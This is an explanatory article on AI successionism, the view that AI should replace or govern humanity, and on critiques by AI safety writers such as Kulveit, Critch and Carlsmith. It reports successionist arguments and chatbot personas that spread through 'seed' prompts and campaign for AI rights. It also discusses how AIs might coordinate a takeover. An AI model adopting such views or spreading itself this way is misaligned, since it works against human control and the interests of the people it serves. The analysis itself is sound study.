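# Critiques of AI successionism from the AI safety community: why the idea spreads and whether it fails as ethics

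## What is AI successionism, and who in AI safety objects to it?

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity, either as the beings whose lives matter or as those who steer the future. Its best-known defenders work in or around the technology industry. Some of its most persistent opponents come from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and writers who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it. Much of their technical work concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people want them to.

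The word "successionism" is recent. "Alignment and Succession", a 2026 series of posts on the blog No Set Gauge, credits it to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The credit seems right. Critch (2024) introduced the word in an October post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, with the phrase "for lack of a better term", which suggests he believed he was coining it, though someone else may have used it earlier.

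Critch used "successionist" more narrowly than people do now, to mean someone who foresees that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it. Critch lists several reasons someone might accept it: selfishness or loyalty to a tribe, fixation on a short-term goal, hatred of humanity, willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, romantic attachment to an AI, and the feeling that AIs are our children. Some of these involve no theory of what makes a future good. For example, someone who only wants to finish a project and doesn't care about the consequences would count. Later writers mostly reserve the word for people who have such a theory.

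Critch's practical concern was that if alignment research produces AI systems that do what their users ask, those systems will also obey users who do not mind if humanity ends. On this view, better engineering does not address the problem of successionism.

### Control and experience

The "Alignment and Succession" series distinguishes two versions of the view. One, control successionism, holds that AIs, not humans, should make the decisions that shape the future. In a mild form, it is the hope that AI will make new institutions possible, because a machine official might be provably incorruptible in a way that no human official is. The series considers this hope reasonable, but raises concerns about the stronger claim that humans should not choose or judge at all, even about their own lives, and that AIs should do so of their own volition.

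Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic creatures, only AIs that have experiences, could be as good as ours or better.

A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might want a benevolent AI to run the world so that humans can keep living comfortably in it. Another person might think AI lives could be as valuable as human ones, but still insist that humans decide whether to be replaced. Critch's indifferent project-finisher holds neither view, which is one reason to keep the original definition separate from the later ones.

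Writers do not yet use the term consistently. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reserves "successionism" for welcoming human extinction and uses "handoverism" for cases where humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. Handoverism is the same as control successionism. The distinction affects who objects, because people in AI safety who find extinction abhorrent do not all reject a handover. Teslo cites the essayist Scott Alexander, who is prominent in AI safety circles and would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, but only once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

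### The case for succession

Successionists give quite different reasons for their view. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher and critic of successionism, gathered several of their statements in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). The roboticist Hans Moravec is less alarmed than others by the prospect of intelligent machines because he sees them as "our progeny", the "mind children" of humanity and a more potent form of ourselves. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), also draws an analogy with parenthood, which implies that succession is nothing to fear. He reasons that we guide and teach our children rather than control them like machines, and that they grow into beings of their own.

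Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, bases his case for successionism on moral worth. He calls for a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports his metaphor, in which consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, is a flame and humanity is the torch that happens to be carrying it. Faggella argues that if AI could carry the flame further, and reach kinds of bliss and value that we cannot imagine, we should let it. His argument requires the successor to be conscious, because on his own terms it would otherwise be worth nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places Faggella among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though his position leaves room for the replacement of humanity as we know it.

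The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, base their argument on physics. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement in 2022 and posts as "Beff Jezos", holds that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and turn it into entropy, and that life arose in this way. He infers that futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy are exponentially more probable, and he argues that people should help this process along rather than try to slow it. The process does not favour biological life over machines, and Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

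Successionists who argue from moral worth can accuse anyone who objects on humanity's behalf of "speciesism", a term from animal ethics for an unjustified preference for one's own species, modelled on racism. The accusation makes a defence of humanity look like prejudice. The best-known example predates the word "successionism" by years. In 2015, as Samuel recounts, the Google co-founder Larry Page favoured letting digital minds take over, and he accused Elon Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. Musk's position has since become harder to read. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacement.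 The metaphor invites that reading, but Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

### How widespread the view is

Samuel reports on an invitation-only symposium about the Worthy Successor idea, which Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that advise the US government on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

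Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The attendance list is evidence that people close to the technology take the idea seriously, but an event that selects for interest in a view cannot show how many other people share it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also says successionist ideas are gaining momentum, but it relies on Samuel for that claim. Teslo, writing from San Francisco in November 2026, thought that welcoming extinction was neither popular nor common there.

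Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. For the control version, Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Both figures are rough personal estimates, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared. Still, the wide gap between them suggests that the two versions have very different levels of support, and that many of the people one might expect to oppose the control version support it.

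The control version of successionism became a public dispute among AI leaders in November 2026, after *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The dispute was not about extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the view attributed to him, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) explains that he opposes giving governance to AI but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to carry out a particular task from end to end, such as driving a car or designing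 a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting, and the title of Williams's post makes plain that Williams does not believe Amodei's denial.

### Expecting succession and wanting it

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." The two views are easy to confuse because predicting that AI will take over can sound much like saying that it should.

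Critch is the clearest example of someone who predicts succession and opposes it. In 2024 Critch gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. Critch saw a 35% chance that we lose control of one of the first highly capable systems and die as a result, and a 50% chance that we survive that stage but then cede the economy to machines, industry by industry, until nothing sustains us. Critch founded a healthcare company partly to make the second outcome less likely. Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to favour AIs over people, and concluded that people should intervene. Hendrycks complains that Sutton and like-minded people seem to confuse evolution with progress and goodness.

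Some people are neither opponents nor enthusiasts, but resigned. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule us all but says, "It's not my preferred outcome". He thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence, and he fears death more than disempowerment. Whether he counts as a successionist depends on how much weight one puts on "acceptable" in the definition. He accepts the handover as a bad bargain, so he would learn nothing new from an argument that it is bad, but evidence that it is avoidable might change his mind.

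The philosopher Émile P. Torres objects to the label for a different reason. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that it hides a larger group of people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by independent AIs but want "posthumans" to supersede our species. These posthumans would be transformed versions of ourselves, perhaps human minds uploaded to computers. This is a fair point about the label's boundary. An uploaded mind would run on the same sort of hardware as an AI but would descend from a person. Samuel found some people at the symposium who hoped to merge with machines and others who were content to be superseded by them.

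Torres goes further and describes the whole movement as bound up with a "pro-extinctionist" outlook, although some members say they want ordinary humans to live on alongside posthumans. Torres argues that such coexistence would not last, because posthumans would have no reason to spend resources on us. That may be correct, but it is a forecast, and members who want coexistence and don't believe the forecast do not favour extinction, even if they are wrong about the risk.

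### The critics

People in AI safety were objecting to succession before the term "successionism" existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, argued in 2009 that a future optimised for slightly wrong values could lose nearly everything worthwhile. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the mistrust of both Nature and bare intelligence that he finds behind Yudkowsky's position. Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, argued against successionism in 2025, defending partiality towards humans, and Kulveit's essay on why such ideas might spread appeared the same year. The No Set Gauge series followed in 2026.

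These writers object on different grounds. Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the survival of biological humans, whereas Panickssery is concerned with humans in particular. Kulveit allows that a wiser future humanity might choose some kind of handover, but objects to the kinds that are likely if nobody prevents them. No Set Gauge takes a much less conditional position, holding that people may keep their place in the world without first proving that they deserve it.

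Not all of these critics deny that AIs could matter morally. Kulveit calls flat denials of AI moral patienthood (the status of a being whose interests count for their own sake) "unsound", and No Set Gauge warns that our civilisation may commit tragedies by mistreating AIs that can feel. Page's charge of speciesism therefore fits them badly. One can think that an AI's suffering counts and still object to a future with no humans left, much as one can recognise strangers' interests without agreeing to give them one's house.

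Most of these critics ask whether successionism is true, but Kulveit mainly asks why people come to believe it, a question with its own vocabulary. A meme, in the sense the biologist Richard Dawkins gave the word in 1976, is an idea that people copy from mind to mind, like a proverb or a tune. A memeplex is a group of memes that spread together, such as belief in an afterlife and rules for reaching it. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs, and it pushes people to change one or the other. For example, a smoker who accepts that cigarettes kill may quit, or may come to think the evidence is weak. The second response is a motivated belief, which may be true but which the person holds partly because it is comforting or convenient, and not because the evidence supports it.

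## Why do critics think successionist ideas spread?

Critics of AI successionism doubt that it is spreading mainly because people find its arguments convincing, and they have offered two other explanations. Jan Kulveit argues that progress in AI makes people uncomfortable and that successionism relieves the discomfort. The "Alignment and Succession" series attributes the spread to the culture around AI and to ideals that many people in the field held before they had any opinion about succession.

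In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous", but most of the essay is about why such ideas would spread whether or not they are true.

### From prediction error to ideology

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, a theory that the brain keeps a model of the world, compares the model's predictions with sensory input, and tries to reduce the difference, called prediction error. People adopt some ideas because they help reduce this error. Knowing that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain improves a person's predictions, and knowing where to hit a rock helps them make the world behave as expected. Other ideas explain away an observation that conflicts with what a person already believes.

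Prediction error can also arise when two of a person's models conflict, which Kulveit equates with cognitive dissonance. He treats dissonance as an unstable state that the mind tends to resolve in any way it can, and an idea can remove the conflict without being true.

Kulveit argues that if many people share the same conflict, an idea that relieves it for one of them will probably relieve it for others, and they will pass it on. Nobody has to design the idea. People alter and recombine what they have heard and repeat the result, and a few of the variants catch on. Kulveit compares this to a huge, undirected parallel search. He allows that ideas also spread because they improve people's lives, include an instruction to spread them, or happen to suit social media algorithms.

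He thinks that once the dissonance is strong enough, some ideology will emerge to relieve it, and the only open question is which one. This seems too strong, because people can live with an unresolved conflict for years, or change what they do instead of what they believe. The mechanism does support the weaker claim that ideas that relieve a common discomfort have an advantage over ideas that don't.

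### Five sources of tension

One of the five tensions Kulveit describes around AI affects the people who build it. He thinks most of them know the basic argument for AI risk, which is that if minds become much more powerful than ours, it is hard to see why we would remain in control or why the future would reflect our values. They are helping to create such minds anyway, which conflicts with the wish almost everyone has to be the hero of their own story. Kulveit treats this wish as part of each person's model of themselves as fundamentally good, a prediction that their own conduct can contradict.

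Another tension is sadness at becoming obsolete. Even if AI harms nobody, it may undermine people's agency, relevance and creative achievements, and they can grieve for these in advance. A third tension is dread of an existential catastrophe, which is so painful to think about that people are tempted to play down its likelihood or reinterpret it as something else. People also fear being on the wrong side of history, which makes it hard to resist whatever looks inevitable. Finally, technology has mostly made life better for a few centuries, so people have come to equate it with progress, and arguments about AI risk conflict with this belief.

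Kulveit offers no surveys or interviews to show that people feel these tensions, but some later testimony fits his list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes Ruxandra Teslo on a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among those who create AI, some of whom want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Teslo also thinks that AI inverts Silicon Valley's founding myth, since for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency. If that is right, AI makes it unusually hard to keep equating technology with progress. Mowshowitz also quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who says that taking the prospect of human-level AI seriously has been the best predictor of success for any entity in recent decades, which gives anyone who believes it a reason to want to side with AI.

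Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people socially close to the development of advanced AI, and to grow as that development nears its goal. There is a little evidence for the social part. According to Williams, Teslo judges that support for a handover is even more common inside AI companies than in the AI safety community, while the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Kulveit would predict this pattern, but people who already like the idea may be more inclined to join an AI company. A handover is also much milder than human extinction, so we can infer little from its popularity about how many people would welcome the end of humanity.

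### A researcher who keeps building

Suppose a researcher at an AI company believes that very capable AI would probably escape human control, spends her days making AI more capable, and thinks of herself as a good person. She could resign, but she would lose her salary, her colleagues and work she enjoys. If she stays, she needs a story that reconciles her belief about AI with her job and her view of herself. Kulveit says the most successful stories will be those in which working on AI makes her a hero, she is on the right side of history, and the future will be good.

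An AI researcher who feels guilty about her work might decide that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI. She would still think the danger is as great as before, but she would see her work as a defence against someone worse. She might say that people have to be close to the technology to make it safe. Or she might conclude that the risk is small and she never had much to feel guilty about, although any alarming result would then threaten her peace of mind.

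Her last option is to decide that succession is good. This story has an unusual advantage, because she can keep believing that humans will lose control. New evidence for that belief will no longer trouble her, since she now sees losing control as part of a good outcome.

Kulveit calls successionism "a less common but unsurprising outcome" of the search for relief. He doesn't say why it is less common, but his account suggests a reason. The other stories let the researcher keep wanting what most people want, including a world their children will inherit. To accept succession, she has to give up or reinterpret that wish, and for most people this would create a new conflict at least as painful as the old one.

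### Old ideas put to new use

Kulveit thinks successionists will mostly recombine ideas that are already popular, and he illustrates these ideas with things people have said.

One reason critics give is contempt for humanity. If humans are cruel and irrational animals, their disappearance seems less of a loss. Kulveit quotes a tweet by Daniel Faggella: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". Parts of modern environmentalism also encourage collective guilt over how humans have treated nature and other animals, which can make it seem only fair for a morally better being to replace us.

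Successionism also draws on the idea of an expanding moral circle, the gradual extension of moral concern to people and animals whom earlier generations disregarded. Kulveit notes that many people in the West grew up with civil-rights activists as heroes, which helps give the charge of speciesism its force. To illustrate the related claim that AIs might have a higher moral standing than humans, he quotes Faggella's description of a being "that is above man as man is above rodents". That hierarchy departs from the civil-rights tradition, whose activists demanded equal standing.

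Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton rely on the idea that AIs are our children. That idea makes the end of humanity look like the ordinary way one generation replaces the next, which people learned to accept long ago.

Kulveit illustrates the appeal to inevitability by quoting Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. If the outcome is fixed, nobody is to blame for bringing it about. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, goes further and treats the outcome as our purpose. She writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", which would make even our obsolescence an achievement. Kulveit thinks nearly every genocidal ideology has included a claim about the direction of history, though he also finds such claims in many other ideologies.

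The last is the worship of strength. Kulveit's example is the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which declares, "We are not victims, we are conquerors," and adapts a passage by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded Italian Futurism and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Kulveit argues that people fail to recognise fascist ideas in contemporary language because popular culture has turned fascists into cartoon villains.

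Some of these quotations do not express successionism. In the same passage, Andreessen says that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite view, and the sentence from Barnett and his co-authors is about the pace of a revolution, not who should survive it. Kulveit presents the quotations only as raw materials for successionism. They show that its component ideas are popular, but not that many people have combined them.

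He has a separate explanation for arguments like Guillaume Verdon's, which derives a goal for humanity from thermodynamics. Questions about what makes anything valuable are very hard, so a clever person can construct a plausible argument for almost any answer, and most listeners cannot tell whether a sophisticated argument is nonsense.

### Chatbots as carriers

Until recently, ideas could spread only through people. Kulveit believes chatbots have changed this, because the characters they adopt, or "personas", can to some extent hold beliefs and pass them on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had already described the wider danger. It argued that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that this will stop being true as AI takes over more of the work.

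Kulveit thinks two pressures shape what chatbots tell people about succession. Without moderation, the personas that last are those that get time and resources from users, for example by claiming to be conscious or by forming an emotional bond. These personas tend to talk about partnership between humans and AI, and about grand theories of history. AI companies, however, want products that seem harmless and content to serve, and they often instruct their chatbots to deny being conscious. Kulveit expects the result to be a soft form of successionism, with more talk of "cosmic evolution" and AI rights than of replacing humans. He considers the overall effect unclear.

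Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, gives evidence that the first kind of persona exists. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found a pattern that was almost absent before January 2025 and surged that April, mostly among users of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o. A user would announce that their AI had "awakened" and then post manifestos the AI had written. Many shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few of these on the later ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Many personas campaigned for AI rights, and some wrote plans for a successor to our civilisation. Lopez found these plans silly and unrealistic.

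Lopez went looking for such cases, so the report doesn't show how common they are. It also describes a different group from the one that most concerns Kulveit. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* identifies heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. Some successful developers were affected too, but they are not the AI researchers with a guilty conscience whom the dissonance theory describes. If chatbots do spread successionist ideas, they may mainly reach people who had no such dissonance to relieve.

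A persona need not intend any of this. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's work, argues that an underlying pattern of information is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A chatbot could sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still be part of a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. The essay predicts that if different ways of spreading favour different traits, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026. It would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform by then.

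In a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit explains why this might be dangerous. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year some 40,000 people had starved. Nobody believes the prophecy today, because it ruined the community that believed it. Kulveit infers that there has always been a limit to how much an idea can harm its believers and still survive. This limit would not apply to an idea that spreads mainly among AIs, just as a virus that lives mainly in one species can be very deadly to another. He thinks outright self-destruction is less likely than ideas that persuade people to devote resources to spreading them, and he names successionism as an example of what could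 go wrong. He expects people to develop cultural justifications for giving the future to AI, so that losing control "will probably feel fine".

One reader objected that this argument proves too much. Most ideas don't need Xhosa believers either, yet they have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another reader answered that such ideas might merely be indifferent to the Xhosa. That seems right, but it weakens the argument, because removing a limit on harm only makes harmful ideas possible, and something else has to make them likely.

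### Kulveit's defences

Kulveit mainly proposes that people learn about the process. He hopes this awareness will act as a "weak antibody", so that people stop and think when they meet a surprisingly elegant answer to their worries about AI, especially one that makes them a hero. The researcher, for example, would notice how convenient it is that the end of humanity has turned out to be good. He also suggests ways to tolerate the discomfort, such as spending time in nature, sitting with the feeling, and asking whether some of it comes from an underlying anxiety. He gives no evidence that any of this works. Whether a convenient belief is more likely to be false is a separate question.

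Kulveit also wants better pro-human ideologies. Many existing ones depend on denying that AI can do much, and they will fail as AI improves. Others flatly deny that AIs could matter morally, and he expects AIs to undermine those by arguing on their own behalf. He adds some ethical arguments against succession in an appendix, but his defences are mostly meant to help people live with the tension without needing an ideology to remove it.

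### The attraction of an ideal

The "Alignment and Succession" series begins its cultural account with San Francisco, where its author suggests it is easier than anywhere else to see humans as fallen. The author contrasts the city's splendid driverless cars and natural surroundings with its human side, which looks wretched or ridiculous: people with addictions on the streets, an ineffective local government, and tech workers who complain about being single. The author also thinks that almost every subculture in the city has a narrow idea of what is valuable, such as pure intellect, pleasure or money. This account is an impression, and San Francisco can't be essential to successionism, since Sutton has long been based in Alberta.

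The next explanation is trust in impersonal procedure. When something goes wrong in a modern institution, "I followed the protocol" is an acceptable excuse and "I trusted my friend Bob" is not. The author thinks that this has made people suspicious of any decision that rests on one person's judgement, and that obeying an AI takes the habit to its extreme, because anyone who follows the machine's advice is no longer responsible for the choice. This helps explain control successionism but has little to do with the experiential version.

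The author's main explanation is what the series calls neo-Pythagoreanism, after the ancient Greek cult that believed in a hidden mathematical order behind the world. In this account, a child who is good at mathematics finds school easy, is praised by adults, and discovers a realm purer and more coherent than ordinary life, in which one computer can simulate any other and a speck of dust contains enormous energy. Unlike most religions, this realm delivers what it promises, since people who master the subject gain real power over matter. Studying it also takes discipline and makes students feel small. Some respond with wonder, as the astronomer Carl Sagan did, and some, like Eliezer Yudkowsky, want to master the game and become godlike themselves. Others submit, and someone who has spent years learning that the abstract realm is better than the human one may find it natural that a pure intelligence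 should replace us.

The author calls this sentiment "quasi-religious" without meaning it as an insult, and admits to feeling it too. A fascination with Lisp, a programming language its admirers consider beautiful, delayed the author's move into machine learning by at least two years, and some fellow students were willing to take large pay cuts to program in an elegant language. These stories show that the feeling exists and can influence a career. They don't show that it leads to successionism, and the author has the feeling without being a successionist.

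The last driver is a long tradition of moral abstraction. Early Christians thought this world mattered little compared with the glory of God, and utilitarians set aside old prohibitions for the sake of experience in general. The campaigns for women's rights, racial equality and animal welfare all asked people to look past a narrow idea of who counts. The author admires much of this tradition and doesn't think successionism discredits it, but argues that successionists take abstraction so far that they can discard the people it was meant to help.

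Kulveit and the series both mention the expanding moral circle, and the person in the series who obeys a machine to escape responsibility seeks relief much as Kulveit describes. But their main explanations differ. Kulveit's researcher is uneasy and would accept any story that eased her mind, whether or not she found it beautiful. The neo-Pythagorean in the series may never have been uneasy, and is drawn to succession because it resembles something they already love.

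The two explanations predict successionism in different people. If Kulveit is right, it should be most common among those who feel responsible for AI, and someone who left the field would have less need of it. If the series is right, it should also appear among mathematicians and physicists who have never worked on AI, and leaving an AI company would change little. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions. Both explanations could be partly true, since a love of abstraction might produce the idea and a guilty conscience might help it spread.

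They also lead to different remedies. Kulveit advises people to notice their discomfort and put up with it, which would do little for someone who feels none. The series recommends a "certain territoriality" to people who feel they owe the universe an apology for existing, meaning that people may protect themselves and pursue their own goals without first justifying them in objective terms.

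## Does explaining why people hold a view give a reason to reject it?

A debunking explanation is an explanation of why people hold a belief, offered as a reason to doubt that belief. Kulveit's account of successionism can naturally be read as one, since he thinks the idea spreads mainly because it relieves discomfort.

### When a debunking explanation works

Suppose a mother tells a jury that her son is innocent. She loves him and would sincerely believe this even if he were guilty, so her belief isn't evidence of either his innocence or his guilt. If she also produces a train ticket that places him in another city that night, the jury has to examine the ticket. Her love explains why she looked for it but doesn't make it stronger or weaker evidence.

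A debunking explanation therefore counts against a belief only if people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Even then, it removes only the support the belief gets from the fact that people hold it. Any arguments they have given for it still need an answer.

Most cases are less clear than the mother's, because people usually believe things because of both motives and reasons. If AI developers are as likely to accept succession when it is a bad idea as when it is a good one, meeting a developer who accepts it should not change our opinion. If they are twice as likely to accept it when it is a good idea, meeting one should double the odds we give to its being a good idea, however comforting the developer finds it. To debunk successionism completely, Kulveit would have to show that developers are equally likely to accept it whether or not it is a good idea, as well as that they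 find it comforting.

It is hard to say what would be different if an ethical claim were false, since no measurement would change, so it is more practical to watch how someone treats arguments. A researcher who becomes less confident in succession when someone refutes her argument for it is responding to reasons. If she instead finds another argument and is exactly as sure as before, she probably holds the view in large part because it comforts her.

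### Whether Kulveit keeps truth aside

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit aims to explain why successionism spreads without judging whether it is true. He also calls the view false, but he never argues that it is false because it is comforting, so he keeps the two questions separate, at least formally.

The middle of the essay separates explanation from criticism less completely. While listing the ideas that successionists draw on, Kulveit remarks that they tend to avoid hard questions, such as what would make AIs morally valuable and whether replacement should go ahead if living people refuse it. This criticizes their reasoning, and it would matter even if the view never spread. His talk of hosts, antibodies and "virulent strains" also makes successionism sound like a disease before he gives any argument against it.

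Kulveit's replies to comments raise a bigger difficulty. He says that successionism doesn't help people predict what they will observe, control their surroundings or coordinate with each other, as the rule of stopping at a red light does. He also thinks its ingredients are too weak to explain its spread. For example, many ideologies claim to know where history is going, and misanthropy puts people off. Something else must be helping it spread. Good arguments could do that, but Kulveit rules them out because he thinks the arguments for successionism are bad. This is a reasonable way to arrive at the dissonance theory, but the theory then rests on his judgement that the arguments fail, so he could not use it to support that judgement without arguing in a circle.

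### What readers objected to

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, voted Kulveit's post down, although he thought memetic forces were powerful and underrated. He considered it bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three posts: a neutral account of memeplexes that both sides could accept, a case against successionism, and only then an explanation of its spread. He compared Kulveit's approach to a course on cognitive bias that kept using Republicans as its main example. He called the post a new weapon in a fight between two memeplexes, and thought someone could write much the same post about AI safety.

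Kulveit accepted part of this. He agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples, though he finds that readers miss the point of an abstract account without a case study. He said he had "somewhat overlapping concerns about the doom memeplex", the cluster of ideas around AI catastrophe, and had notes for a post about it, but thought the subject was less neglected. He added that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. This supports Ngo's position more than Kulveit's, because if such explanations weaken true and false ideologies alike, the fact that one makes successionism less attractive to a reader is no evidence that successionism is wrong.

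Another reader defended Kulveit by saying that others had already written a great deal against successionism itself. That is a fair answer to Ngo's complaint about the order of the argument, since Yudkowsky had made his case sixteen years earlier, but it doesn't answer the point about AI safety.

One commenter objected to the dissonance theory by appealing to process reliabilism, usually stated as the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The commenter worried that if we explain people's views almost entirely by their wish to reduce dissonance, and ignore the possibility that they reasoned their way to them, we have the same grounds for distrusting almost every belief, including Kulveit's own. Kulveit replied that he doesn't believe most ideas spread by relieving dissonance, and that many spread because they are useful. A third reader concluded from this objection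 that relieving dissonance can't explain all beliefs but could still explain particular ones. That seems right, but Kulveit still has to show that successionism is one of them.

He supports this by repeating that ethics is hard enough for people to argue plausibly for almost anything, and adds that the same is true of long-range forecasting. He therefore expects people without much philosophical discipline to adopt whatever theory of value fits what they already believe. He also says that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people with some competence in philosophy see clear mistakes in the reasoning. He guesses that rigorous thought accounts for only a little of the idea's spread, while the commenter guessed that it accounts for a substantial part.

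The difficulty of ethics is a problem for both sides. If people can find plausible arguments for almost anything, they can find them for the survival of humanity too, and nearly everyone has a personal stake in that conclusion. Kulveit's point about the lack of endorsements from philosophers is better evidence, because it concerns the quality of the arguments, not the motives of the people making them. But Kulveit gives no count, and the lack of endorsements may be partly because few philosophers have considered the question.

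Several readers doubted that the theory describes actual successionists. One thought most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because they assume technological progress is good and never seriously consider the downsides. Kulveit does list faith in progress as a source of tension, but it can only create tension in someone who takes the risks seriously. Another reader asked why ordinary people, who don't build AI, would need a story that makes them heroes. The reply was that this is only one of Kulveit's five tensions, and that the other four affect many more people.

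A commenter sympathetic to succession said they didn't work in AI and so didn't have the temptations Kulveit describes. They argued that if there are many "recipes for ruin", such as technologies that would let a few people destroy everyone, humans will probably find them within a few centuries even without AI's help. Powerful AI would be better than we are at protecting itself, and it might protect us too. Building it would then be the best way to make sure that some intelligence survives in the solar system.

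This argument assumes that we are likely to destroy ourselves without AI, and that an AI's survival would be worth something if we were gone. Both assumptions can be challenged, but the commenter's job and feelings don't affect whether they are true.

### The charge that AI safety fears difference

Opponents of AI safety also have a debunking explanation. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and the rest to fear of change, which he thinks grows when we don't know what future AIs will be like. He calls the result "othering", treating AIs as an alien group to be feared and controlled. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he proposes that the single factor that best explains why people disagree about AI risk is how much they "other" the AIs. If he is right, many critics of successionism are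 rationalising a prejudice, much as Kulveit thinks successionists are rationalising their guilt.

Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's charge as an argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or have such values, so he concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

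Hanson's charge of prejudice depends almost entirely on whether he is right about future AIs and future humans. If AIs are more dangerous than future humans, the fear of them has an ordinary explanation and isn't prejudice. The charge therefore has the same weakness as Kulveit's theory, since both become plausible only after we have decided that the other side's arguments fail.

Hanson gives two reasons to expect AIs to resemble us. Companies will design them to fit into jobs and social roles that humans now fill, and laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this enough. An AI can fit into the human economy without having values like ours, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

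A commenter under Carlsmith's essay thought he had missed part of Hanson's case, that AIs won't necessarily unite against us. Clever people could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be divided in the same way, and an AI trying to organise a takeover would risk exposure every time it approached another AI. This is a good reason not to treat all AIs as a single enemy. But as another commenter suggested, if few of those AIs are reliably aligned, competing AIs might be little better for humans than united ones.

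Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that, even without AI, our descendants might come to have values we would find horrifying. Hanson argues that human values have changed greatly over the centuries, mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change, and only slightly through rational reflection. Carlsmith doubts that the change will be so extreme, but asks what would follow if it were. For anyone who cares about the future, the obvious conclusion is to try harder to influence our descendants' values, which is the opposite of what Hanson wants.

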